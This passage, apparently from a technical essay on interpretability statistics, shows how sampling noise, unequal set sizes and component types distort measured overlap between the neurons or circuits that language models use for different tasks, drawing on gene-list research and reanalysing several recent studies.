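At very large k, the overlap rises to 100%, mostly because of chance, as it does at the end of every overlap curve. In GermanBERT, chance overlap reaches 10% only when k is about 11 million, so this range begins far above the cutoff of 1,000.

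The second range is the most informative because a bivariate normal relation can't produce a falling curve, even when the ranking uses absolute values, as it does here. Where the curve falls, the swaps must therefore agree more closely on their top weights than on the weights just below, as in pair 1, and a single overlap figure at k = 1,000 couldn't have shown this.

The sweep only partly supports the choice of cutoff. Drechsel and colleagues chose k = 1,000 because it lies in the first range for most models and groups, but the overlap is also high in that range. A larger k would have given a lower reported overlap in many cases. The comparison with the control group is more robust, since the article groups stay above it at every cutoff up to k = 10,000. Even 10,000 weights are less than 0.01% of GermanBERT's total, and the same fraction of Gemma 2 2B's MLP neurons would be about 22 neurons.

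Drechsel and colleagues take the high overlap as evidence against a purely rule-based mechanism. They also cite experiments in which applying one swap's changes altered article choices in unrelated grammatical settings. The overlap is weaker evidence than the experiments because all the swaps in a group exchange the same two words. A model that followed the grammatical rules perfectly might still use the same weights to produce *die* instead of *der* once it had determined the gender and case.

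## The overlap that noisy rankings produce and permit

A neuron's score for a task comes from a limited number of prompts. Another batch of prompts for the same task would give slightly different scores, and so a different top-k set. This noise limits the overlap between tasks that use the same neurons, because even two sets for the same task won't fully match if they come from different batches. The overlap between those two sets is the noise ceiling. Noise can also create overlap between tasks that have nothing in common, if it pushes the same neurons up both rankings. The overlap that noise produces by itself is the noise floor.

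### True scores plus noise

*Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2007) calculates how many of the true top K objects remain in the top K when their scores are measured with noise. In its model, each of N objects has a true score, and the researcher sees that score plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance for every object.

For a fixed cutoff fraction, the overlap settles on a single value as the number of neurons, N, grows. Its distribution is a bell curve whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so in a large pool the overlap depends on the size of the noise and hardly at all on which errors occur. With 1.3 million neurons and a 1% cutoff, it would typically vary by less than half a percentage point. It will vary more with real neuron scores, because errors are independent in the model, while one odd prompt can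 shift thousands of real neurons at once.

Zuk and colleagues compared the overlap with Kendall's tau, which they define as the share of all pairs of objects that two rankings put in the same order. If the true scores are also normally distributed, the expected value is

tau = 1/2 + arctan(spread of true scores / spread of noise)/π

where "spread" means standard deviation. When the two spreads are equal, tau is 0.75, but the measured top 10% contains only 47% of the true top 10%. The paper concludes that top-K overlap is much more sensitive to noise than tau.

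Part of that gap comes from the scales of the two values, which the paper warns aren't directly comparable. Random rankings give a tau of 0.5 but an overlap of 0.1 at this cutoff. When both measures are rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, tau is 0.50 and the overlap is 0.42, a modest difference. The difference is large at the stricter cutoffs that neuron studies mostly use, where the rescaled overlap is 0.27 at the top 1% and 0.16 at the top 0.1%.

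### Reliability and the number of prompts

Reliability, r, is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same task's scores. It equals the share of variance in the measured scores that comes from real differences between neurons, so r = 0.5 when real differences and noise contribute equal variance.

A measurement correlates more strongly with the truth than with another measurement, because only one of the two lists contains noise. The correlation with the true scores is √r, or 0.71 when r is 0.5. If the scores are normal, the bivariate normal formula from the previous section turns both correlations into overlaps:

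| Cutoff q | Chance | Two measurements of one task | One measurement and the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 47% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 17% |

At r = 0.5, two measurements of the same task therefore share only 13% of their top 1% of neurons, a Jaccard index of about 0.07. A researcher who found that overlap between two different tasks might call them largely separate, but no two tasks measured this noisily could be expected to overlap much more.

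One way to estimate r is to split the prompts at random into two halves, score every neuron on each half, and correlate the two lists. Another starts by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured scores, as Zuk and colleagues did for their data, where the error variance was known. For neurons, the squared standard error of each score, averaged over the pool, can serve as the error variance. If the measured scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 2, r is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5.

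More prompts raise the reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from the theory of mental tests, gives the reliability after multiplying the number of prompts by m:

new r = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose 500 prompts give r = 0.5. The formula then predicts these overlaps at the top 1%:

| Prompts | Reliability | Two measurements | Measured and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 13% | 27% |
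| 1,000 | 0.67 | 24% | 40% |
| 4,500 | 0.90 | 54% | 67% |
| 49,500 | 0.99 | 85% | 89% |

The first two rows also show that split halves understate the ceiling for the full sample. If a researcher splits 1,000 prompts in two, the sets based on 500 prompts each overlap by 13%, while the ceiling for sets based on all 1,000 is 24%. Two tasks that overlapped by 20%, each measured with all its prompts, would then seem to exceed the ceiling. The researcher can either use half-size samples to compare the tasks as well, or correct the ceiling with the Spearman–Brown formula, which for two halves is 2r/(1 + r). The formula applies to correlations, so the researcher has to correct r first and then convert it into an overlap.

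Two recent papers measure this instability directly in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resamples the prompts, finds a circuit for each sample, and reports the mean and variance of the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. It attributes high variance to scores that vary widely between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) plots the same index against the number of connections kept, for four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. It also proposes a scoring method, CEAP, whose circuits are at least as stable under resampling as those of an established method, EAP-IG. Measuring the ceiling at each cutoff by resampling is safer than calculating it from r, because r depends on the whole pool and the conversion assumes normally distributed scores.

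### How many patients a gene list needs

Cancer researchers encountered the noise ceiling twenty years ago. Several groups measured the activity of thousands of genes in tumours and listed those that best predicted whether the disease would return. Their lists for the same kind of patient had very few genes in common. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues showed in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* that the list changed with the choice of patients even within a single dataset, and that the same analysis could have produced many equally predictive lists.

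Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast-cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their gene lists to overlap by half. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* applied its model to six cancer datasets, using lists of the top 1% of genes. The overlap between the measured list and the true one reached about 50% only at around 1,000 patients, while the lists then in use came from a few hundred patients or fewer. Simulations with 500 repetitions closely matched the calculated values.

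The two results are consistent. The figure of several thousand is for the overlap between two measured lists, and the figure of about 1,000 is for the overlap between a measured list and the truth. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 50% overlap takes slightly more than twice as much data in the first case as in the second.

In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) checked the prediction on real patients by pooling eight breast-cancer datasets into one of 1,372 samples. Kim drew 200 random subsets of each size, listed the top 100 genes for each subset, and compared every pair of lists. The average overlap was 1.33% with 100 patients and 16.56% with 600. Kim considers this a good match for the 2006 calculation, which predicted a 20% overlap with 500 to 800 patients and a 50% overlap with 2,000 to 3,000.

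The match is probably weaker than it looks. Two random subsets of 600 patients from the same 1,372 share about 262, so their errors are partly the same. Lists from separate patients would have overlapped less, so the true requirement may be higher than the 2006 estimate.

With 300 patients per list, predictions about patients from different gene lists agreed 94.61% of the time, even though the lists had low overlap. Many genes' expression levels rise and fall together, so one gene can substitute for another. The same could be true of neurons, in which case two sets with low overlap might still serve the same function in the model.

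All these figures depend on how the true scores are distributed. Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, simulated a case in which only 100 of 20,000 genes matter, all equally. The measured scores still looked normal, so they passed the check that the earlier papers had used on their data, yet those papers' method greatly overestimated the number of patients needed. We can calculate the size of the error. With 1,200 patients, the measured top 100 would include about 64 of the genes that matter, whereas a normal distribution of true scores with the same variance predicts about two.

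The gap between the genes that matter and the rest helps in Jacobovic's case. Shen and Kolaczyk (2026), in *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks*, proved how large such a gap must be in a related problem. They rank the N nodes of a network by their number of connections, after noise has added some connections and deleted others. For small k, the measured top k matches the true top k with high probability if the gap between the kth node and the next is larger than about √(2 ln(N − k)) times the noise. If the gap is smaller, recovery keeps failing in some networks however large N becomes.

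The two main examples give very different results. In networks that grow by attaching new nodes to well-connected ones, a few hubs have far more connections than the rest, and the measured top k is almost always right if false connections are rare enough. In dense networks whose connections form at random, the top nodes are nearly tied, and under moderate noise at least half of the measured top k are wrong on average.

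For a pool of 1.3 million neurons, the formula would require a gap of about five standard errors at the cutoff. A task with a few dominant neurons might have such a gap at k = 10, but is unlikely to have one at k = 1,000, where neighbouring scores are very close. A ceiling measured at one cutoff therefore can't be reused at another.

### Correcting for noise in both tasks

Noise also lowers the correlation between the scores of two different tasks, A and B. If the errors in the two tasks are independent, the attenuation formula gives

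measured correlation = true correlation × √(r_A × r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the two reliabilities. Take two tasks whose true scores have a correlation of 0.8, each measured with a reliability of 0.5. Their measured scores have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At the top 1%, the true sets share 38% of their neurons but the measured sets share only 8.7%.

To estimate how many neurons the tasks share, one can divide the measured correlation by √(r_A × r_B), which gives 0.8 again, and convert the result into an overlap. This works only as well as the normal model fits. When reliability is low, small errors in r also make a large difference, and the corrected correlation can even exceed 1. Dividing the measured overlap by the ceiling gives 8.7/12.9, or 67%, while the true overlap is 38%. The 67% is the measured overlap as a share of what identical tasks would reach, not an estimate of how many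 neurons the tasks share.

### Overlap from noise alone

So far, every score has had the same amount of noise. This was nearly true in the gene studies, because the researchers transformed their correlations to give every gene the same error variance. With equal and independent noise, the floor is the chance overlap. Attribution scores can differ in noise, because a neuron whose activation or gradient varies widely across prompts has a noisier total than one that barely varies, and the same neuron may be noisier in every task.

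Let p_i be the probability that noise alone puts neuron i into a task's set. If the probabilities are the same for both tasks and the errors are independent, neuron i is in both sets with probability p_i². The noise floor is then

f = (sum of all p_i²) / (sum of all p_i)

which equals q when every neuron has the same chance of selection and is higher whenever the chances differ.

Suppose that no neuron matters for either task, but the scores of 1% of the neurons have five times as much noise as the rest. The scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and each task's set contains the neurons with the highest signed scores.

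| Cutoff q | Chance overlap | Noise floor | Share of each set from the noisy 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.26% | 0.26% | 22% | 93% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 31% |
| 3% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 4% |

At the strictest cutoffs, only noisy neurons score high enough to enter a set. Both tasks' sets effectively come from a pool a hundred times smaller, so their overlap is a hundred times the chance value. As the cutoff loosens, ordinary neurons enter the sets and this baseline overlap falls back towards chance.

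A researcher who tested only 0.1%, 1% and 10% would find an overlap of about 10% each time and could easily mistake it for a stable shared core. Testing more cutoffs shows that the curve rises to 22% and then falls to 6%. A falling curve rules out a bivariate normal relation, as the previous section explained, but this example shows that it can occur even when no neuron matters for both tasks. Using more prompts doesn't make the rankings any less random, because it shrinks all the errors by the same factor.

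The floor is higher when the ranking uses absolute scores. Noise alone lifts a neuron above a positive threshold less than half the time, so with signed scores the floor stays below 50% until the cutoff reaches half the pool. With absolute scores, large negative errors count too, and the floor at the top 1% in this example is 32% instead of 10%. Drechsel and colleagues ranked weights by absolute size in their study of German articles, so unequal noise could account for some of the overlap they found. Unequal noise is less likely to explain the difference between their article groups and the control group, because it should raise the overlap in both.

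Taking absolute values prompt by prompt before summing is even worse, because the errors no longer cancel. A neuron with five times the noise gets a total five times as high. With enough prompts, both tasks' top 1% would consist of exactly the same noisy neurons.

Unequal noise also affects the ceiling. In the example, two measurements of the same task overlap by 10% at the top 1%, just as two different tasks do, although the reliability is zero. A high split-half overlap therefore doesn't prove that the selected neurons matter. In *Stability and aggregation of ranked gene lists*, Boulesteix and Slawski (2009) give the extreme case of a rule that always returns the same ranking, whatever the data, and so is perfectly stable but useless. They add that ranking genes by the raw difference between two groups of patients often gives more stable lists than methods that take each gene's variability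 into account, but may pick the wrong genes. Unequal noise could cause this. Dividing each neuron's score by its standard error would remove the problem, but the ranking would then favour neurons with consistent effects over neurons with large ones.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the 200 most important connections in language models for each of several text-grading tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits of any two tasks shared about half or more of their components (attention heads and MLP blocks). Circuits traced from two halves of the same task's data overlapped at least as much as those of two different tasks, and the researchers conclude that sampling noise did not produce the shared part.

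The comparison shows that the circuits are repeatable, but noise biased toward the same components everywhere would produce the same pattern. In a stronger test, Feldhus and colleagues fed the model an altered prompt and restored only the selected connections to their original values. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the grading signal, while random connections recovered almost none, a result that noise could not produce. Two of the four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B's circuits for comparing chatbot answers and for rating Yelp reviews. Recovery stayed near zero for both, so their overlap with other tasks could still be partly noise.

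### Estimating the floor by flipping signs

A researcher can estimate the floor from the same scores that produced the sets, provided the score of each neuron on each prompt is still available. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each prompt in task A, toss a coin. On tails, multiply the scores of all neurons on that prompt by −1.
2. Add up the scores over the prompts, rank the neurons and select the top k.
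3. Do the same for task B with new coin tosses, and record the overlap.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the overlaps at each cutoff.

Flipping the signs of some of a neuron's scores removes any real effect, because the scores no longer have a consistent sign. If the neuron has no real effect, its positive and negative scores already cancel out on average, so the flips don't change the distribution of its total. In both cases, a neuron whose scores swing widely still has wide swings after the flips. Flipping all the scores for a prompt together also preserves the correlations between neurons.

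Real effects inflate the noise estimate, because randomly flipping the sign of a score that is large on every prompt makes it swing widely. A neuron whose average score is three times its standard deviation would seem to have about 3.2 times its actual noise. If both tasks rely on that neuron, the procedure counts real sharing as noise. Subtracting each neuron's average score before flipping largely solves this.

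Flipping also assumes that scores are spread roughly symmetrically around their average. A neuron that responds strongly to one prompt in a hundred and slightly negatively to the rest violates this assumption, and with few prompts the estimated floor will be unreliable. If the analysis takes the absolute value of each prompt's score, flipping has no effect, and the "floor" equals the observed overlap. The method also cannot detect errors that repeat on every prompt, such as a consistent bias in attribution patching, because they look the same as real effects.

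Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, faced the same problem with test questions instead of neurons. They added meaningless text to the questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each one. Because they sampled a limited number of answers, accuracy on some questions would seem to change even if the text had no effect. To estimate this false change, they drew both the "with" and "without" answers from the set without added text, compared them, and subtracted the difference from the change they had measured. Neuron studies rarely have a condition in which the true effect is known to be zero, so they need something like sign flips instead.

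### Noise that two tasks share

The attenuation formula and the floor calculation both assume that the errors in one task are independent of those in the other. This fails when the tasks use the same prompts or templates. Suppose a researcher builds a test of verb agreement and a test of pronoun choice from the same 200 nouns. If a few of the nouns are rare words that strongly activate certain neurons, those neurons may get high scores in both tasks by accident. With c as the correlation between the two tasks' errors, the attenuation formula gains a second term:

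measured correlation = true correlation × √(r_A × r_B) + c × √((1 − r_A) × (1 − r_B))

Two tasks with unrelated true scores, reliabilities of 0.5 and c = 0.5 would have a measured correlation of 0.25. Their top 1% sets would share 4.4% of their neurons, over four times the 1% expected by chance.

Using separate data for each task removes the overlap that comes from shared items. In the example, one task could use the first 100 nouns and the other the remaining 100. Zhang and colleagues found that separating data had a large effect when they tested whether added text changed a model's accuracy most on the questions where the model was unsure. The correlation was strong when they measured both quantities from the same answers, but only 0.21 when they used separate answers. If both tasks must use the same prompts, the sign-flip procedure should use the same coin toss for both tasks on each prompt,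 so that the floor includes the shared noise.

This problem could also affect the circuits of Feldhus and colleagues, who define a model's "latent evaluator" as the overlap between its circuit for rating a text from 1 to 5 and its circuit for classifying the text, for instance as acceptable or not. Both circuits come from the same texts, so some of the overlap may reflect those texts rather than the act of judging.

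Templates are harder to deal with, because they can affect every prompt in a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so it analyses each template separately. In the grading study, by contrast, rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as little as switching to the other half of the data. Only renaming the prompt's field labels made a noticeable difference. The effect seems to vary with the task and the kind of change.

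A random split of the prompts puts every template in both halves, so template-specific effects count as reliable signal and make the ceiling too high for claims about the task in general. Splitting by template avoids this. The sign flips should then also apply to whole templates, but five templates give only 32 sign patterns, too few to estimate the floor precisely.

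## Score thresholds and consensus rules: sets of unequal size

The chance and noise calculations so far assume that both tasks keep the same number of neurons. With score thresholds and consensus rules, the two sets can differ in size, and loosening the cutoff can make one grow much faster than the other.

Allowing sets of unequal size makes sense because some behaviours depend on fewer neurons than others. Arora and colleagues recovered almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons. A fixed k of 2,000 would pad that set with about 1,800 neurons that add almost nothing, and the overlap with another task would depend mostly on the padding. The drawback is that the Jaccard index then reflects the sets' sizes as well as how many neurons they share.

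### A ceiling on the Jaccard index

Let the two sets have a and b members, with a the smaller number. They can share at most a neurons, and together they contain at least b, so

J ≤ a/b

If one task has 200 neurons and the other has 2,000, J can't exceed 0.10, even if the larger set contains all 200. The two sets would share ab/N neurons on average by chance. In a pool of 100,000, that is 4 neurons, so J would only rise from about 0.002 at chance to 0.10 at complete containment.

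The overlap coefficient, which divides the shared neurons by the size of the smaller set, can always reach 1. Its chance value is b/N, however, so a task with a very large set will seem to contain part of every other task. Subtracting the expected overlap from both the observed and the largest possible overlap, as Kuncheva's index does, corrects for this:

(m − ab/N) / (a − ab/N)

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying or reversing a string. They found each operation's circuit by learning which activations the model could do without, so circuit size was not fixed in advance. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it had pairwise Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and overlap coefficients of about 0.60. Unequal sizes explain little of the gap between the two measures,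 because equal-sized sets with the same Jaccard indices would have overlap coefficients of 0.53 to 0.59.

Size matters more for the copying circuit, the smallest of the ten. Most pairs had a Jaccard index of only 0.20 to 0.30, yet Mondorf and colleagues found that the copying circuit was largely embedded in the others. The circuits for several other operations could also copy strings, while the copying circuit performed poorly on their tasks. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models compute and check arithmetic, likewise reports both measures for the connections in its circuits.

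The overlap coefficient doesn't show which set contains the other, so Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measure containment in each direction: the share of A's members that are in B, and the share of B's that are in A. They extracted circuits for one copying task from prompts made of rarer or more common tokens. The rare-token circuits were systematically larger, but connections that appeared in only one circuit also helped with the other prompts. In all but the smallest of five models, a core shared by most of the token-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The difference in size came from the choice of prompts, with no reliable sign that the model computed anything differently.

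### Knowledge neurons

An early and influential use of a score threshold comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They looked for the neurons that BERT uses to recall single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They wrote each fact as about nine fill-in-the-blank prompts and scored BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons on each prompt with integrated gradients. Two rules then selected the neurons:

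1. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
2. Keep those that pass on more than 70% of the prompts. Then raise or lower the 70% in steps of five points until the average number of neurons is between two and five.

When the threshold is set at 20% of the highest score, every neuron's selection depends on the top neuron's score. Suppose four neurons score 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The threshold is 0.02, so all four pass. If the top neuron's score rises to 0.30, the threshold rises to 0.06 and the other three drop out, although their scores haven't changed.

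The second rule largely fixes the size of the sets in advance. Dai and colleagues report an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they adjusted the rule until it gave roughly that many, so the average can't be evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar and localised the grammatical number of words such as "this" and "these" to two neurons. They also pointed out that the usual measures of localisation depend on both thresholds. Their alternative compares the full lists of scores from all of a task's prompts, without selecting any neurons. With two prompts, it reduces to the absolute cosine similarity of the two lists.

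Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average. Facts about different relations shared 0.09, which Dai and colleagues fairly describe as almost none, since at most one pair in eleven shared any neurons. But random sets of four BERT neurons would share only about 0.0005 on average, so facts about different relations still overlapped roughly 200 times as much as expected by chance.

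The choice of score affected the overlap far more than the size of the sets did. Ranking neurons by activation alone gave 3.96 neurons per fact, about the same number as integrated gradients, but facts about different relations shared 1.92 of them. The shared neurons were probably active on almost any text. Setting the neurons chosen by activation to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5% on average, compared with 29% for those chosen by integrated gradients.

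### One rule, six tasks, very different sizes

Li and Subramani use a consensus rule much like the second step, but they vary its settings instead of tuning them to a target size. With 1,000 prompts per task, they vary K, the share of units kept on each prompt, from 1% to 30%, and the consensus threshold P from 50% to 100%. They do this with integrated gradients and relevance patching. The units are either single MLP neurons or whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks).

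The five models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks are:

- two-digit addition
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt
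- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions

Li and Subramani first measured how much of a single prompt's set belongs to the set for the whole task. At K = 10% and P = 50%, the median for components was 90.7% under integrated gradients and 61.1% under relevance patching. For neurons it was only 2.5% and 3.7%, so the task's set leaves out nearly all the neurons that scored highly on a typical prompt. Chance can't explain the neurons that remain, because a neuron with a 10% chance of entering each single-prompt set would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 sets, and the task's set requires 500.

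This share and the size of the task's set are closely linked. Every neuron in the set appears in between half and all of the single-prompt sets, so the share must lie between half and all of the ratio of the two sizes. A task whose prompts keep bringing up the same neurons therefore gets a large set, and one with varied prompts gets a small set. The sizes for Llama 3.2 3B under integrated gradients, calculated by adding the shared and unshared neurons that Li and Subramani report for P = 50%, differ enormously:

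| Task | K = 1% | K = 10% | K = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 28 | 200 | 1,192 |
| ARC Easy | 56 | 384 | 2,073 |
| Addition | 304 | 916 | 1,627 |
| IOI | 130 | 1,553 | 4,649 |
| Boolean logic | 295 | 2,734 | 10,484 |
| CopyColors | 547 | 6,767 | 19,934 |
| *Each single prompt* | *2,294* | *22,938* | *45,875* |

At K = 10%, the CopyColors set is 34 times as large as the ARC Challenge set. CopyColors prompts closely resemble one another, while science questions vary in subject and wording, so the difference in size doesn't mean that copying a colour takes more neurons than answering a science question.

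The sets also grow at different rates as K increases. At K = 1%, the addition and Boolean logic sets are almost equal in size, so their Jaccard index could be at most 0.97. At K = 20%, the Boolean set is more than six times as large as the addition set, and the maximum drops to 0.16. Changing K therefore changes the highest possible Jaccard index as well as the actual overlap. Raising P from 50% to 75% shrinks the neuron sets by a factor of 5 to 10, and at P = 100% they are empty.

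### Addition and its five partners

At K = 10% and P = 50%, the neuron sets of any two tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, which reached 0.35 to 0.56. When Li and Subramani varied K and P, the average index over all pairs of tasks stayed at or below 0.12 in every model. Neuron overlap therefore looks low at every cutoff, but the underlying counts vary more than the Jaccard index does.

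Li and Subramani compare the addition set in Llama 3.2 3B with the sets for the other five tasks. At K = 1%, an average of 3 neurons are in both sets, 301 are only in the addition set, and 208 are only in the other task's set. The remaining columns below are calculated from these averages and are not results from the paper.

| K | Shared / addition only / partner only | J | Share of addition's set | Shared by chance | Ratio to chance |
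|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 / 301 / 208 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.28 | 11 |
| 5% | 22 / 603 / 953 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 8 |
| 10% | 51 / 865 / 2,277 | 1.6% | 5.6% | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 164 / 1,463 / 7,503 | 1.8% | 10.1% | 54 | 3 |

The chance values are ab/N, where a and b are the set sizes and N = 229,376. At K = 10%, the addition set has 916 neurons and the average partner has 2,328, so the chance value is 916 × 2,328 / 229,376 = 9.3. The Jaccard indices are approximate because they are calculated from average counts, not by averaging the five separate indices. The first ratio is also rough because the "3" is rounded.

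From K = 5% to K = 20%, the Jaccard index barely changes, the share of addition's neurons that the average partner also uses nearly triples, and the ratio to chance falls by more than half. The share rises partly because the partner sets become eight times as large, which by itself would raise it from 0.4% to 3.3%. The ratio falls partly because its maximum possible value drops from about 580 at K = 1% to 28 at K = 20%. The share exceeds chance at every cutoff, and the excess grows with K, from 0.9 percentage points at K = 1% to 6.7 at K = 20%. Even so, addition shares few neurons with the other tasks at any of these cutoffs.

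At K = 10%, ARC Challenge shares an average of 74 neurons with each other task, for a Jaccard index of about 0.03. But its set has only 200 neurons, so another task's set contains 37% of them on average, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

ARC Easy accounts for some of this. Even the lowest Jaccard index reported for the two ARC tasks, 0.35, would mean that the ARC Easy set contains about three-quarters of the ARC Challenge set. The highest possible index for sets of these sizes is 0.52. If the ARC Easy set contained all 200 ARC Challenge neurons, the other four tasks' sets would still have to contain an average of 21% of them, compared with the 1.3% expected by chance.

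Much of that could come from CopyColors, which is also multiple-choice. The Jaccard index for that pair can't show whether it does, because the index could be no higher than 0.03 even if CopyColors' set included every one of ARC Challenge's neurons. Li and Subramani conclude that neuron sets overlap only between closely related tasks. That fairly summarizes the Jaccard indices, but a small set may still lie largely inside a larger one when the index for the pair looks negligible.

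### Specificity at larger cutoffs

Li and Subramani also compare tasks without an overlap measure, by setting one task's neurons to zero and measuring how many percentage points of accuracy each task loses. The specificity gap is a task's loss when its own set is disabled, minus its average loss when each of the other five tasks' sets is disabled. With neuron sets chosen by integrated gradients, the gap averages 29.4 points at K = 10% and 18.1 at K = 30%. With relevance patching, it falls similarly, from 26.8 to 14.8.

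The average hides large differences between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B at K = 10%, disabling addition's own neurons removed all of its accuracy. CopyColors and the two ARC tasks lost 55% to 72% of their accuracy when their own neurons were disabled, compared with 26% to 31% when another task's neurons were disabled. Boolean logic and IOI showed no gap. The Boolean logic result is weak evidence, since the model was close to guessing on that task even with all its neurons active.

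The decline at larger K seems to show that looser sets are less specific to their tasks, even though their average Jaccard index stays low. Set size could also explain the decline. In Llama 3.2 3B, the CopyColors set grows from 3% of all MLP neurons at K = 10% to 18% at K = 30%, and disabling that many neurons would probably damage any task.

Unequal sizes also distort the gap at a single cutoff. For ARC Challenge at K = 10%, the gap compares disabling its own 200 neurons with disabling an average of about 2,500 from another task, which makes its set look less specific than it is. The CopyColors set looks more specific than it is, because disabling its own 6,767 neurons is compared with disabling an average of about 1,150. Disabling equal-sized random subsets of each set would make the comparison fairer.

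### When MLP blocks fill every set

Whole components seem to give the opposite result from neurons. Under integrated gradients, each model's average Jaccard index between tasks is between 0.36 and 0.80 for every K from 5% up. In the two Gemma models at K = 10%, pairs of tasks range from 0.62 to 1.00, and Boolean logic and IOI can have identical sets. Li and Subramani argue that component sets are not specific to their tasks because the sets overlap this much.

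Much of this overlap arises because integrated gradients selects almost entirely MLP blocks, and only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks. The other 208 are attention heads. Two random sets of 22 drawn from all 234 components would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. If they were drawn from the 26 MLP blocks, they would share 18.6 blocks on average, for an index of about 0.73. The index couldn't fall below 0.69, because each set leaves out only four blocks. The observed values can be slightly lower because some sets include a few heads and the sizes vary.

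This baseline is a calculation that doesn't appear in the paper, although its first version, which covered only whole components, did warn that sets dominated by MLP blocks are bound to overlap. To include such a constraint in the chance overlap, one can calculate it separately for each type of component and add the results:

expected shared = (a₁ × b₁)/N₁ + (a₂ × b₂)/N₂

Here a₁ and b₁ are the numbers of MLP blocks in the two sets, N₁ is the number in the model, and the second term does the same for attention heads. Li and Subramani's published set sizes and compositions give these approximate values for addition at K = 10%, averaged over its five partners:

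| Model | Observed shared components | Chance, one pool | Chance, by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 2.4 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 4.8 | 20 |

In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap is more than eight times chance when all components are pooled, but almost exactly at chance when component type is taken into account. The overlap therefore shows only that MLP blocks score higher than heads in each task, which is unsurprising because a block contains 9,216 neurons while a head is only one-eighth of a layer's attention.

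Llama 3.2 3B's sets contain more heads, and the tasks share more of them than chance predicts. Addition's set includes all 28 MLP blocks, so it shares every block in any other task's set, about 18 on average. The other eight or so shared components are heads, while fewer than two would be expected by chance. The Jaccard index is about 0.12 for heads alone, compared with 0.29 for all components.

Only three heads belong to all six tasks' sets in this model. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that carries little information about the task. Another attends mainly to the body of the prompt, including the digits in addition problems and the names in IOI sentences.

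The dominance of MLP blocks also affects comparisons between scoring methods. For the same task, integrated gradients and relevance patching select component sets with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two different tasks under integrated gradients. The 0.56 is high partly because integrated gradients fills the Gemma models' sets with the same few MLP blocks whatever the task, while relevance patching selects a mixture of blocks and heads. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the choice of method matters more than the choice of task.

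The specificity gaps fit this explanation for the Gemma models. With integrated gradients, the gap for components is about one point or less, as expected when every set disables most of the model's MLP blocks. With relevance patching, it rises to more than 13 points in both Gemma models. But in the Llama and Qwen models it stays close to zero with relevance patching too, so the conclusion that components aren't specific to tasks is better supported for those models.

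Neuron sets can have a milder form of the same problem, because high-scoring neurons tend to lie in the later layers. If both tasks' neurons all came from the same half of the layers, their chance overlap would be twice ab/N. The formula for component types also works here, with one term for each layer.

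## A percentile sweep across 46 tasks and six models

When every task keeps the same percentage of neurons, set size no longer distorts the comparison, but the researcher still has to choose the percentage. Han and colleagues chose 0.1% and then repeated their analysis at three other cutoffs. The average overlap was higher for tasks from the same domain than for tasks from different domains at every cutoff, but the ratio between the two averages fell from 5.4 to 1.4.

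Their question came from neuroscience. Separate networks in the human brain support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about the physical world. Han and colleagues sorted their 46 tasks into these four domains and asked whether a language model's neurons divide the same way. At the top 0.1%, the average Jaccard indices were:

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a prompt pair | Same domain | Other domains | Ratio |
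|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 or 130 − 129 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 4.6 |
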